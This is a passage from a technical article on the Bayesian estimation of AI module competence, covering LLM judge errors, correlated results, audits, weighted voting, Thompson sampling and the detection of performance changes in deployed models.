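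### Judges whose errors differ between modules

As long as p and q are the same for every module and sum to less than one, the modules' judged rates are in the same order as their competences. With different error rates, the order can reverse. Suppose module C has a competence of 0.80, and the judge has p = 0.1 and q = 0.2 on its work. Module D has a competence of 0.70 but writes more persuasively, and the judge has p = 0.3 and q = 0.05 on its work. C's judged rate is 0.66 and D's is 0.755. Correcting both with one shared pair of error rates can't restore the order, because it subtracts the same number from both rates and divides both by the same positive number less than one, which widens the gap between them.

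*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) identifies one reason for such differences. A model acting as judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger models, whose correct answers they couldn't recognise.

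The length of the work matters as well. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, report an earlier analysis of agents that carry out tasks on the web. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the agents' action records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest, though length alone may not explain the drop. If someone measures a judge's error rates as p₀ and q₀ and applies them to a module for which the true rates are p and q, the corrected estimate is off by

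$$\frac{\theta\,(q_0-q)+(1-\theta)(p-p_0)}{1-p_0-q_0}.$$

For example, if p₀ = 0.2 and q₀ = 0.05, but a module that works in long sequences has q = 0.45, then a true competence of 0.6 gives a "corrected" estimate of 0.28. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that a shared correction never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, and the 95% interval for Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's was entirely below zero. The judge's value of 1 − p − q was 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09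 for Gemma, so its verdicts on Gemma were little better than chance. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − p − q for each model and treating a clear difference as a reason to distrust a shared correction. The lack of a clear difference is weaker evidence that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the two values were statistically indistinguishable, yet the shared correction produced a 9-point gap, with high confidence, between models that were practically tied.

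Hosseini and colleagues suggest a majority vote of three judges. This helps if the judges make different mistakes, but often they don't. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer as another judging model in 73 of the 84 cases where that model was confidently wrong. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Ameur and colleagues note that voting can also reduce accuracy. If a judge recognises a long success only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent calls will recognise it 35% of the time.

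### Correlated results

A module's own results can be redundant in the same way. Suppose a module always succeeds on half of all tasks and always fails on the other half, so that θ = 0.5. If it attempts one task from the first half 100 times, a controller that starts from Beta(1, 1) and counts every attempt will estimate the module's competence as 101/102, or about 0.99. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes two draws, first a task from the population and then an attempt at that task. Repeating only the attempt makes the posterior converge to the module's success rate on that one task.

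Tasks that share a template, a customer or a code repository cause a milder version of the problem. If any two results in a batch of n have correlation ρ (rho), the variance of the batch's success rate is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent results. The batch is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent results, and this effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ.

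*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet model five times on each of 87 tasks and measured ρ = 0.78. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 every time. Five runs of a task are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.78), or 1.21 independent results, so all 435 runs are worth about 106. A controller can allow for this by adding 0.24 to α or β after each run instead of 1, which roughly doubles the standard deviation of the estimate. Even a thousand runs of one task would be worth only 1.28 independent results. A fixed budget is therefore better spent on more tasks with fewer repeats, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends.

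Fractional counts are an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a beta-binomial model instead, which applies the hierarchical model from the previous section to batches rather than modules. The beta-binomial model is more accurate but requires more than addition.

The correlation within a batch has to be measured, because it varies widely and even small values matter when batches are large. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (2026) found values between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs on a programming benchmark. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each rule generates about 45 questions, and results within a rule have a correlation of about 0.9. The whole benchmark therefore gives about as much information as 130 independent questions, and the margin of error on a typical score is 7.5 percentage points instead of 1.2.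 *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of similarly ranked models on a general-knowledge test and found that the differences between them had a median correlation of only 0.001 within a subject. One pair had a correlation of 0.036, which still inflated the variance more than thirtyfold because there were about 860 questions per subject.

Ignoring the dependence between related tasks can make equally good modules appear to differ. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 code repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, they found at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations, compared with 3.5% when they treated each repository as a unit.

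### When nothing has failed

Doubts about independence matter most for a module with a perfect record. Salako and Zhao studied assessors who want to show that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. Each assessor has a Beta prior for the failure probability and sees a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. They then calculate the worst-case confidence, as in the previous section. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. An assessor who assumes independence becomes certain that the system is good enough, which, with enough tests, is the most optimistic conclusion the assessor's beliefs allow.

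A simplified example with three possibilities shows how further successes can lower confidence that a system is good. An assessor gives a 60% probability to a good system that fails independently on one demand in 20,000, 35% to a bad one that fails independently on one in 1,000, and 5% to one that fails slightly more often than the target allows, but whose results all repeat the first. After 10,000 successes, the bad system is practically ruled out and confidence in the good one has risen to 88%. But even a good system has less than a 1% chance of completing 100,000 demands without a failure, while a system that only repeats its first result has a 99.99% chance. After 100,000 successes, confidence in the good system has therefore fallen to 7%.

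Real assessors would rarely believe in perfect repetition, and Salako and Zhao place the 5% doubt where it lowers confidence most. But similar problems can occur in practice, such as when all the tests are easy in the same way or a faulty judge passes everything. In a follow-up, they found that confidence levels off instead of collapsing if the software might contain no faults at all. With a 70% prior belief in fault-free software and a 5% doubt about independence, confidence approaches 93%. They also found that occasional isolated failures can help, because a failure followed by a success shows that results don't simply repeat. Consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of isolated ones. Salako and Muhammad later found the same rise and fall in confidence in a model that separates false alarms from missed hazards.

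### A changed mix of tasks

Overall competence can fall while competence on every kind of task stays the same. Suppose a coding agent completes 90% of small fixes and 60% of new features:

| | Small fixes | New features | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tasks | 75% of tasks | 25% of tasks | 0.825 |
| Next 1,000 tasks | 25% of tasks | 75% of tasks | 0.675 |

After the first 1,000 tasks, the plain posterior has a mean close to 0.825 and a standard deviation of 0.012, so it almost rules out the rate of 0.675 that applies next. After 2,000 tasks, its mean is 0.75, which is the average over both periods and is wrong for each of them. If the new mix lasts, the estimate converges to 0.675, but it is still at 0.69 after 10,000 tasks of the new mix. Even if the agent had improved by five percentage points on both kinds of task, its overall competence would have fallen to 0.725.

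The mix of tasks can also distort comparisons between modules. Suppose a second agent completes 85% of small fixes and 50% of new features, worse than the first agent at both. If the controller learns to send most of the new features to the better agent, that agent's overall success rate will be 0.675, while the worse agent, which gets mostly small fixes, will have a rate of 0.76. Separate estimates for each kind of task avoid both problems, provided that the log records the kinds that matter.

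The same requirement applies to tests before deployment. In their follow-up, Salako and Zhao require each test case to come up as often in testing as it will in real use. Salako and Muhammad count a monitor's decisions only within one set of conditions, such as driving in a city by day on dry roads within a certain speed range. A new mix of work can also change the judge's error rates, because judges make more mistakes on some kinds than on others.

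### Diagnostic checks

The simplest check compares the next block of results with what the posterior predicts. For a module at Beta(α, β) with mean μ, the number of successes in the next m tasks has

$$\text{mean}=m\mu,\qquad \text{variance}=m\mu(1-\mu)\,\frac{\alpha+\beta+m}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

The last factor allows for the remaining uncertainty about θ. The classifier from earlier, at Beta(191, 11), should get about 47.3 of its next 50 tasks right, with a standard deviation of 1.8. It has a 1.3% chance of eight or more failures and a 0.16% chance of ten or more. A surprising block shows that something is wrong, but finding the cause requires looking at the success rate for each kind of task. If those rates are unchanged, the mix of tasks has changed. If they have moved, the cause may be the judge or a change in the module. The check can't detect a judge that was wrong from the start, because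 the posterior predicts that judge's future verdicts well.

Another check is whether success counts vary more between blocks of tasks than chance would explain. Suppose a module's successes in ten blocks of 50 tasks are 46, 44, 45, 30, 43, 41, 29, 45, 42 and 35, an overall rate of 0.8. If the results were independent, the counts would have a variance of 50 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 8. The actual variance is 40.2, about five times as large. Multiplying this ratio by nine, the number of blocks minus one, gives a test statistic of 45. With independent results, the statistic would exceed 28 only about once in a thousand times. The ratio also estimates 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of tasks per block and ρ is the correlation between results in the same block. This puts ρ at about 0.08, so the 500 results carry roughly as much information as 100 independent ones.

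The choice of blocks determines what this test can detect. Blocks by date reveal periods of good and bad performance, and blocks by customer or template reveal groups of similar tasks. If every block contains the same repeated tasks, the blocks will have similar results and the test will miss the repetition.

A check for runs of failures uses the order of the outcomes, which the counts leave out. If ten failures fall at random among 200 tasks, the expected number that directly follow another failure is 0.45, and the chance of three or more is below 1%. If all ten came at the end, nine would directly follow another failure. A run of failures may come from a corrupted state, a batch of hard tasks or a module that has stopped working, and the test can't distinguish between these causes. It also has little power when failures are rare, since two failures can form at most one adjacent pair.

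None of these checks can detect a judge that makes errors at a steady rate, even if the errors are unintentional. To detect such errors, people must re-judge a random sample of each module's results. Suppose the judge passes 650 of 1,000 tasks and people re-judge 100 of them. They find eight tasks that the judge wrongly passed and three that it wrongly failed, a net error of five in 100, so the corrected estimate is 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60. Its standard deviation is about 0.035, compared with 0.049 for the 100 human verdicts alone. The method requires only that the sample is random, so the judge's error rates can differ between modules or kinds of task. In Ameur and colleagues' comparison of four agents, random audits like this kept the bias below 0.003, while the shared correction was off by as much as 0.245.

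A manual audit can't reveal mistakes that the human reviewers share with the judge, and it covers only the period the sample came from. People can also read too much into the result if they recalculate it constantly and stop when it looks decisive. The posterior doesn't depend on when anyone looks at it, but the usual guarantee for a 95% confidence interval applies to a single look. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 tasks and recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every task. The intervals contained the true value throughout in only 54% of the audits. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

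## Using the estimate to select and weight modules

A controller can use competence estimates to decide whether to keep using a module, how to combine several modules' answers, or which module should get the next task. These decisions also determine which modules produce further results, and so which estimates can still improve.

### Trust thresholds

The simplest rule is to stop using a module when its estimated competence falls below a trust threshold c. The threshold should depend on the stakes. If a success is worth G and a failure costs L, using the module pays off on average when θG exceeds (1 − θ)L, which gives

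$$c=\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a failure costs four times as much as a success is worth, c is 0.8.

The controller can compare c with the posterior mean or with a lower bound, such as the value that θ exceeds with 95% probability. The choice makes no difference for module A, the classifier at Beta(191, 11), but it matters a great deal for a new module:

| Posterior | Mean | 95% lower bound | Successes in a row to reach 0.8 on the mean | Successes in a row to reach 0.8 on the lower bound |
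|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(191, 11), module A | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta(9, 1), new, informed prior | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0 | 5 |
| Beta(1, 1), new, uniform prior | 0.50 | 0.05 | 3 | 13 |

With a uniform prior, three successes in a row are enough to bring the mean up to the threshold, but a module that is right only half the time gets three in a row one time in eight. If thirteen in a row are required instead, that module passes only one time in 8,192, but a module with a competence of 0.9 passes only about a quarter of the time. Either way, a new module that starts below the threshold can't accumulate these successes in normal use, so someone has to test it first.

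For a single task, the mean is the right number to compare with c, because it is the probability of success. Penalising uncertainty makes more sense when the prior itself is doubtful. In *CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026), each agent's prior comes from its own stated confidence, which may be inflated. An agent hands a task to another agent only if the other's score is at least 0.05 higher than its own, where the score is the posterior mean minus half a standard deviation. Agents using this rule resolved 31.4% of 300 software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, compared with 26.5% when they used the mean alone.

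Qiao also simulated a new kind of task on which a generalist succeeded 40% of the time and untested specialists 35%. Using the mean alone sent 13.6% of tasks to the wrong agent, while the lower-bound rule sent none. This happened because the lower-bound rule never delegates without evidence and the generalist happened to be better, so the rule would have been wrong every time if the specialists had been better.

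### Weighted votes

When several modules answer the same yes-or-no question, the controller can combine their votes. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate the result under two assumptions: the modules make errors independently, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. A yes vote from a module with competence θ then multiplies the odds of yes by θ/(1 − θ), and a no vote divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns this into addition, so each vote gets the weight

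$$w=\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta},$$

and the answer with the larger total wins.

Module A, with an estimated competence of 0.946, gets a weight of 2.85, and a module at 0.6 gets 0.405. Seven modules at 0.6 that all disagree with A fall just short of outvoting it, but eight are enough. A module at 0.5 gets no weight, and one below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite answer.

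Some systems, including MDForge from the first section, weight opinions by the posterior mean instead. Two modules at 0.6 would then outvote A with a combined weight of 1.2. But when both disagree with A, the odds that A is right are 17.4/(1.5 × 1.5), or 7.7 to 1, so the vote would be wrong in 89% of these cases.

The formula requires the true competences, but a controller has only estimates. If it used the raw success rate, a module with one success in one attempt would get an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the weight θ − ½, where θ is the observed success rate. This weight is always finite but can't take full advantage of one very good module. With a Beta posterior, the probability that the next vote is right is the posterior mean, so the weight is ln(α/β), which is also finite. One success from a uniform prior gives ln 2, or 0.69, and a module with no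 results gets zero. Berend and Kontorovich show that the Bayesian version of the problem has an optimal rule, unlike the non-Bayesian version.

All of this assumes that the modules make errors independently. Suppose the eight modules at 0.6 are copies of one model and always vote alike. Together they should have the weight of one module, 0.41, but the formula gives them a total of 3.24. That is enough to overrule A, even though A would be right in 92% of those disagreements.

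Different models can also share errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. The log-odds formula gives the more accurate models the largest weights.

For two modules, the controller can allow for shared errors by recording which was right each time they disagreed. If C was right in 12 of 15 disagreements with D, the controller should follow C the next time they disagree, whatever their overall success rates. Keeping such records becomes impractical for larger groups, since ten modules can split in 1,024 ways. A cruder option is to give all modules built on the same model a single vote.

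### Weighting numerical outputs

For numerical outputs, the usual weight is the estimated precision τ. If the modules' errors are independent and average zero, the best weighted average and its variance are

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sum_i\tau_i x_i}{\sum_i\tau_i},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{\sum_i\tau_i}.$$

For example, module E has a precision of 0.625 and outputs 20, while module F has a precision of 2.5 and outputs 22. The combined estimate is (0.625 × 20 + 2.5 × 22)/3.125 = 21.6. Its standard deviation is 0.57, slightly lower than the 0.63 for F alone.

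Shared errors can make this average worse than the better module's output. If the errors of E and F have correlation r, the weighted average has variance 0.32 + 0.256r, while F alone has variance 0.4. Above r = 0.31, the controller would do better to ignore E. At r = 0.77, the average has standard deviation 0.72, although the formula still gives 0.57.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three models have equal precisions and this correlation, together they provide as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models.

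Allowing for correlation can help. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation in which a commuter learns which route is fastest when delays on different roads share causes such as the weather. A method that modelled the shared delays found good routes substantially faster than one that treated every road as independent. But the method needed the correlations in advance, whereas a controller would have to estimate them from tasks that its modules have in common.

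### Thompson sampling

Often the controller can call only one module. A greedy rule always chooses the module with the highest posterior mean, so it can keep choosing a weaker module. Suppose three modules start at Beta(1, 1), with true competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the controller happens to try the weakest first and that module succeeds twice, its mean rises to 0.75 while the others stay at 0.5. With more calls its mean settles near 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the controller may never try the other two. Russo and colleagues simulated this case and found that the greedy rule often failed to settle on the best module within 1,000 rounds.

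Thompson sampling avoids this by adding randomness in proportion to uncertainty. For each task, the controller:

1. draws one random value from each module's Beta posterior;
2. gives the task to the module with the highest draw;
3. updates that module's counts with the result and leaves the other modules' counts unchanged.

Thompson sampling selects each module with the posterior probability that it is the best. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It explores the third because five trials leave its success rate uncertain, and it avoids the second because that option is almost certainly worse than the first. A rule that explores at random would try the second as often as the third.

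Letting a language model choose the module can be worse than using a formula. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two agents, which were right 60% and 50% of the time, and showed them each agent's record. Over 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually committed to one agent within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. Committing to the worse agent lost only about five right answers, and 50 rounds are too few to separate 60% from 50% reliably. The more serious problem is that the models didn't go back to test the other agent. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each agent's success rate, kept testing both and mostly settled on the better one. In the paper's larger experiments, prompting models to explore often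 did worse than choosing at random.

### REDEREF

REDEREF, a controller built by Hosseini and colleagues, applies Thompson sampling to 16 agents. Six are specialists in biology, finance, law, medicine, electrical engineering and mathematics, each with its own document collection. The other ten are general conversational agents for subjects such as fitness, literature and geography. Each test task combines questions from four to six agents, so no single agent can complete it.

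Each agent's estimate starts at Beta(1, 1) or, if the memory feature is on, at a prior built from past tasks:

$$\alpha_i=1+\sum_m K_m\,e^{-0.1\,\Delta t_m}\,y_m,\qquad \beta_i=1+\sum_m K_m\,e^{-0.1\,\Delta t_m}\,(1-y_m).$$

Here K is the similarity between past task m and the new task, Δt is the age of the result, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A success five time units ago on a task with a similarity of 0.8 adds 0.49 to α. This is a sensible way to use evidence from past tasks, but the formula doesn't limit the prior's strength, so an agent with a long history can start with a prior that new results barely change.

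The system then draws a value for each agent and calls the one with the highest draw. A judge decides whether the answer succeeds, using automatic tests where they give a clear pass and a language model otherwise. If the answer fails, the system adds the judge's criticism to the query and tries again. After each call, a cooldown blocks that agent for a few rounds so that one lucky verdict can't lead to repeated calls. The loop ends when an answer succeeds, the budget runs out or further attempts stop helping.

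Hosseini and colleagues compared this with the same system choosing agents at random:

| | Random choice | REDEREF |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 96.46% | 96.65% |
| Tokens used, relative to random | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Agent calls, relative to random | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Time to first success, relative to random | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Agents tried per task | 11.54 | 10.67 |
| Unhelpful agents tried per task | 6.62 | 5.65 |

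Success rates were nearly equal because both methods eventually solved almost every task through repeated attempts. REDEREF's advantage was therefore efficiency, with 28% fewer tokens and 17% fewer calls. But the number of agents tried per task fell by only 7.5%, and the paper doesn't explain how this fits with the 17% drop in calls. More than half of the agents REDEREF tried were still unhelpful.

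Over 55 electrical-engineering tasks, the estimate for the relevant specialist rose from 0.50 to 0.84, but the average number of rounds before the system called that specialist fell only from 8.1 to 6.9. Going through 16 agents in random order without repeats would take 8.5 rounds on average. The evaluation compares REDEREF only with random choice, so it doesn't show whether simply matching agents to tasks by subject would have done as well.

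The way the system assigns credit may partly explain the modest gain. Hosseini and colleagues define θ as the probability that calling an agent now improves the set of answers collected so far, but the update records whether the judge accepted the result as a success. An agent that supplies the second of five necessary pieces can therefore get a failure, while the agent that supplies the last gets the success.

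#### The bound on losses from judging errors

Hosseini and colleagues also prove a limit on what an unreliable judge can cost. They measure the cost as regret, the expected number of successes lost compared with always using the best agent. As before, p and q are the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. If they are the same for every agent and sum to less than one, the judge leaves the agents' order unchanged but shrinks every difference in competence by a factor of 1 − p − q. Each unit of loss in the judged results then stands for 1/(1 − p − q) units of real loss. With N agents and T tasks, this gives

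$$\text{regret}=O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{NT\log T}}{1-p-q}\right),$$

where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". The numerator comes from earlier work on Thompson sampling with a perfect judge. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), for instance, analyses the version that starts every option at Beta(1, 1).

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the limit rises by a third, and with p = q = 0.4 it is five times as high. This limit is for the worst case over all possible competences. For two particular agents, the number of tasks needed to tell them apart grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − p − q)², which is 25 in the second case.

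The assumption of equal error rates is a larger problem. In the previous section's example, C was better than D but had a judged success rate of 0.66 against D's 0.755. Thompson sampling would settle on D and keep losing ten successes in every 100 tasks, so no bound of this form could hold. The proof also assumes that each agent's θ is fixed, but in REDEREF θ depends on which answers the system has already collected.

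#### The impairment test

To test whether REDEREF adapts, Hosseini and colleagues ran 50 normal tasks and then 50 in which they replaced the biology agent's output with consistently poor answers. The agent's average estimate fell from 0.35 to 0.23, and its useful contributions fell from 12 to zero. The average score of the final answers fell from 84.5 to 81.8 out of 100. They describe the drop in the estimate as almost 50%, but the figures in their table give 34%.

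The zero is weak evidence about the controller, because an agent forced to give poor answers can't make useful contributions however often the system calls it. The fall in the estimate is better evidence, but the estimate falls faster when the history is short. If a module's counts sum to S, lowering its mean from 0.35 to 0.23 takes about 0.52 × S failures in a row, which is about 10 when S is 20 but more than 500 when S is 1,000. The biology agent's record was probably short after only 50 normal tasks, so the test can't show how the controller would treat an agent with years of good results.

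The test also used the easiest kind of change to notice, a complete and permanent failure. It didn't include a partial decline, and the agent was never restored to see whether the system would use it again. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that early failures could lead the system to exclude a competent agent too soon, especially if the agent's performance fluctuates.

### Modules that aren't used produce no data

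This exclusion is a general problem. Thompson sampling updates only the module it selects, so a module's posterior stays the same for as long as the controller doesn't use it. Consider a module with two successes and eight failures from a uniform prior, which puts it at Beta(3, 9). Its developer then fixes it, and its true competence rises to 0.95. If the best alternative reliably draws about 0.9, the repaired module needs a draw above 0.9 to get a task. The probability is

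$$P(\theta>0.9)=\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{11}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{11-k}\approx 4.6\times10^{-8},$$

or about 5 in 100 million. At 1,000 tasks a day, the expected wait for a single retry is about 60 years. Thompson sampling gives up on modules that are almost certainly worse, which saves tasks when competence is fixed but prevents the controller from noticing an improvement.

UCB is less prone to this because its bonus for a module that isn't being used keeps growing. In a standard version, the bonus is √(½ ln t / n), where t is the total number of tasks and n is the number given to that module. With 2 successes in 10, the module would get another try after about 27,000 tasks in total, much sooner than under Thompson sampling but still almost a month at 1,000 tasks a day.

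A trust threshold can also permanently exclude good modules. Suppose a module with a competence of 0.9 starts with a Beta(9, 1) prior, and the controller drops it if its estimated mean falls below 0.8. The controller will drop the module if it fails twice before its third success, which happens about 5% of the time. The controller then gets no further results to correct the estimate. If the module had been lucky instead, its estimate would have been too high, but continued use would have corrected it. Records of abandoned modules are therefore more likely to understate competence than to overstate it.

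*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that no selection rule can fully avoid this problem. If a rule loses R successes over T tasks when nothing changes, then under mild conditions there is a case in which a neglected option temporarily becomes the best and the rule loses at least a constant multiple of T/R. The fewer tasks a rule assigns to apparently inferior options, the longer it can take to detect that one has improved. For standard UCB, R grows only with log T, so its loss in the changing case is at least of order T/log T, which is almost proportional to T. The best that any rule can guarantee across both cases is a loss of order √T.

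### Scheduled test tasks

The remedy is to test every module at fixed intervals, whatever its estimate. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this in cycles. The controller first gives each of N modules one task, then selects modules by its usual rule until the cycle reaches N/a tasks, where a is the share of tasks set aside for testing. With 16 modules and a = 0.05, each cycle has 320 tasks, 16 of them tests. If the controller keeps separate estimates for ten kinds of task, each cycle needs 160 tests and has 3,200 tasks.

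Each test costs the difference in competence between the best module and the one tested. If the best has a competence of 0.9 and the tested module 0.25, a test loses 0.65 successes on average. Testing less often saves some of this but delays the discovery of an improvement. Let f be the fraction of tasks used to test one module, g the loss per test, m the number of tests needed to notice an improvement, and d the gain per task from using the improved module. If the module improves once in L tasks, the approximate total loss and the value of f that minimises it are

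$$fgL+\frac{md}{f},\qquad f=\sqrt{\frac{md}{gL}}.$$

With g = 0.65, L = 100,000, m = 20 and d = 0.05, the best schedule tests the module once every 255 tasks. It loses about 255 successes to testing and another 255 to late discovery. Without tests, an improvement near the start of the period would go unused, and up to 5,000 successes would be lost. The minimum loss grows with the square root of L, consistent with Garivier and Moulines' limit.

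Nobody knows m, d or L in advance, so the formula is mainly useful for choosing a rough frequency. A controller can also run the tested module alongside the best one and keep only the best one's answer, which takes extra computation but doesn't make the output worse. This isn't possible when the tested module takes actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment. Gerogiannis and colleagues found that learning which options to test can work better than testing all of them in turn.

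Scheduled tests supply new evidence, but the controller also has to give it enough weight. If it adds the results to the old counts, the module at Beta(3, 9) needs 78 successes in a row before its mean reaches 0.9, which takes about 20,000 tasks at one test every 255 tasks. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore combine their schedule with a detector that discards the old results when it finds a change. Another option is a discounted form of Thompson sampling, which gradually reduces the weight of old results.

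## What happens to the estimate when performance changes

Modules in use often change, sometimes without notice to the people who depend on them. The plain posterior then lags behind the modules' current performance, and we can calculate the lag with simple algebra.

### Evidence that deployed modules change

Some of the clearest evidence comes from providers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and then a routine change to traffic distribution raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to reach the same wrong server, so some users got many degraded answers in a row while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations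 missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The software around a model can also change its competence. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding agent, and reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints. Meanwhile, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every remaining turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. An instruction to write less then lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* adds that the API, through which developers call the models directly, was unaffected. The same model therefore needed separate estimates for Claude Code and the API.

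OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent and found several small causes rather than one large fault (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). Some older hardware performed slightly worse, users were connecting more tools, and more sessions ran long enough for the model to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowers accuracy each time.

Outside measurements suggest that such changes are common, though their frequency varies greatly between providers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and tracked the probabilities of the first word of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks, which hosts other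 developers' models. A change in these probabilities doesn't necessarily mean a loss of competence. For example, one of the 37 was probably only a superficial change in how the system converts text to tokens.

Other changes were more than superficial. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compared hosts of a single model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. The developer's own endpoint was stable, while at another host almost every check indicated a new change. A controller should therefore treat the same model at two hosts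 as two modules.

A fixed version name doesn't rule out changes either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a Claude model under a name Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. At the low-effort setting, the model used its thinking mode in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. The judge can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o as an evaluator and found an effect in all eight runs in May 2026, but in none of eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update, which is plausible but unconfirmed. If a judge's error rates shift, every module it scores will seem to have changed.

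In the best-known early example, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had dropped from 84% in March to 51% in June. They compared two versions of the model, so their result shows that an update can lower accuracy, not that a single version deteriorates. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) now runs about a hundred small tests every day. In August 2026, the three best models often swapped places from one day to the next. A single test changes a model's score by about one percentage point, so some of these swaps may be due to chance.

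Announced upgrades also matter, because a controller may carry the old version's counts over to the new one. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores changed by an average of eight percentage points from one generation to the next, and scores on a truthfulness test fell on average.

### The delay after a jump

Suppose a module's record contains N pseudo-counts with mean μ when its competence jumps to p. After n more tasks, it should have about np more successes, so the expected posterior mean is

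$$\frac{N\mu+np}{N+n}.$$

Setting this equal to a threshold c and solving for n gives the delay:

$$n=\frac{N(\mu-c)}{c-p}.$$

Module A, the classifier at Beta(191, 11), has N = 202 and μ = 0.946. If its competence falls to 0.5, its estimate takes 98 tasks to reach 0.8 and 698 to reach 0.6. The second figure is much larger because the estimate changes more slowly as it approaches the true value. Its error after n tasks is N/(N + n) times the original error, so halving the error takes N tasks and reducing it to a tenth takes 9N. These figures are averages, and in a single run the 98 typically varies by about 17 tasks in either direction.

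Smaller declines take longer to show:

| A's new competence | Tasks until the mean reaches 0.8 | Failures among those tasks | Tasks if the record were ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 37 | 368 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 49 | 980 |
| 0.7 | 294 | 88 | 2,940 |
| 0.75 | 588 | 147 | 5,880 |

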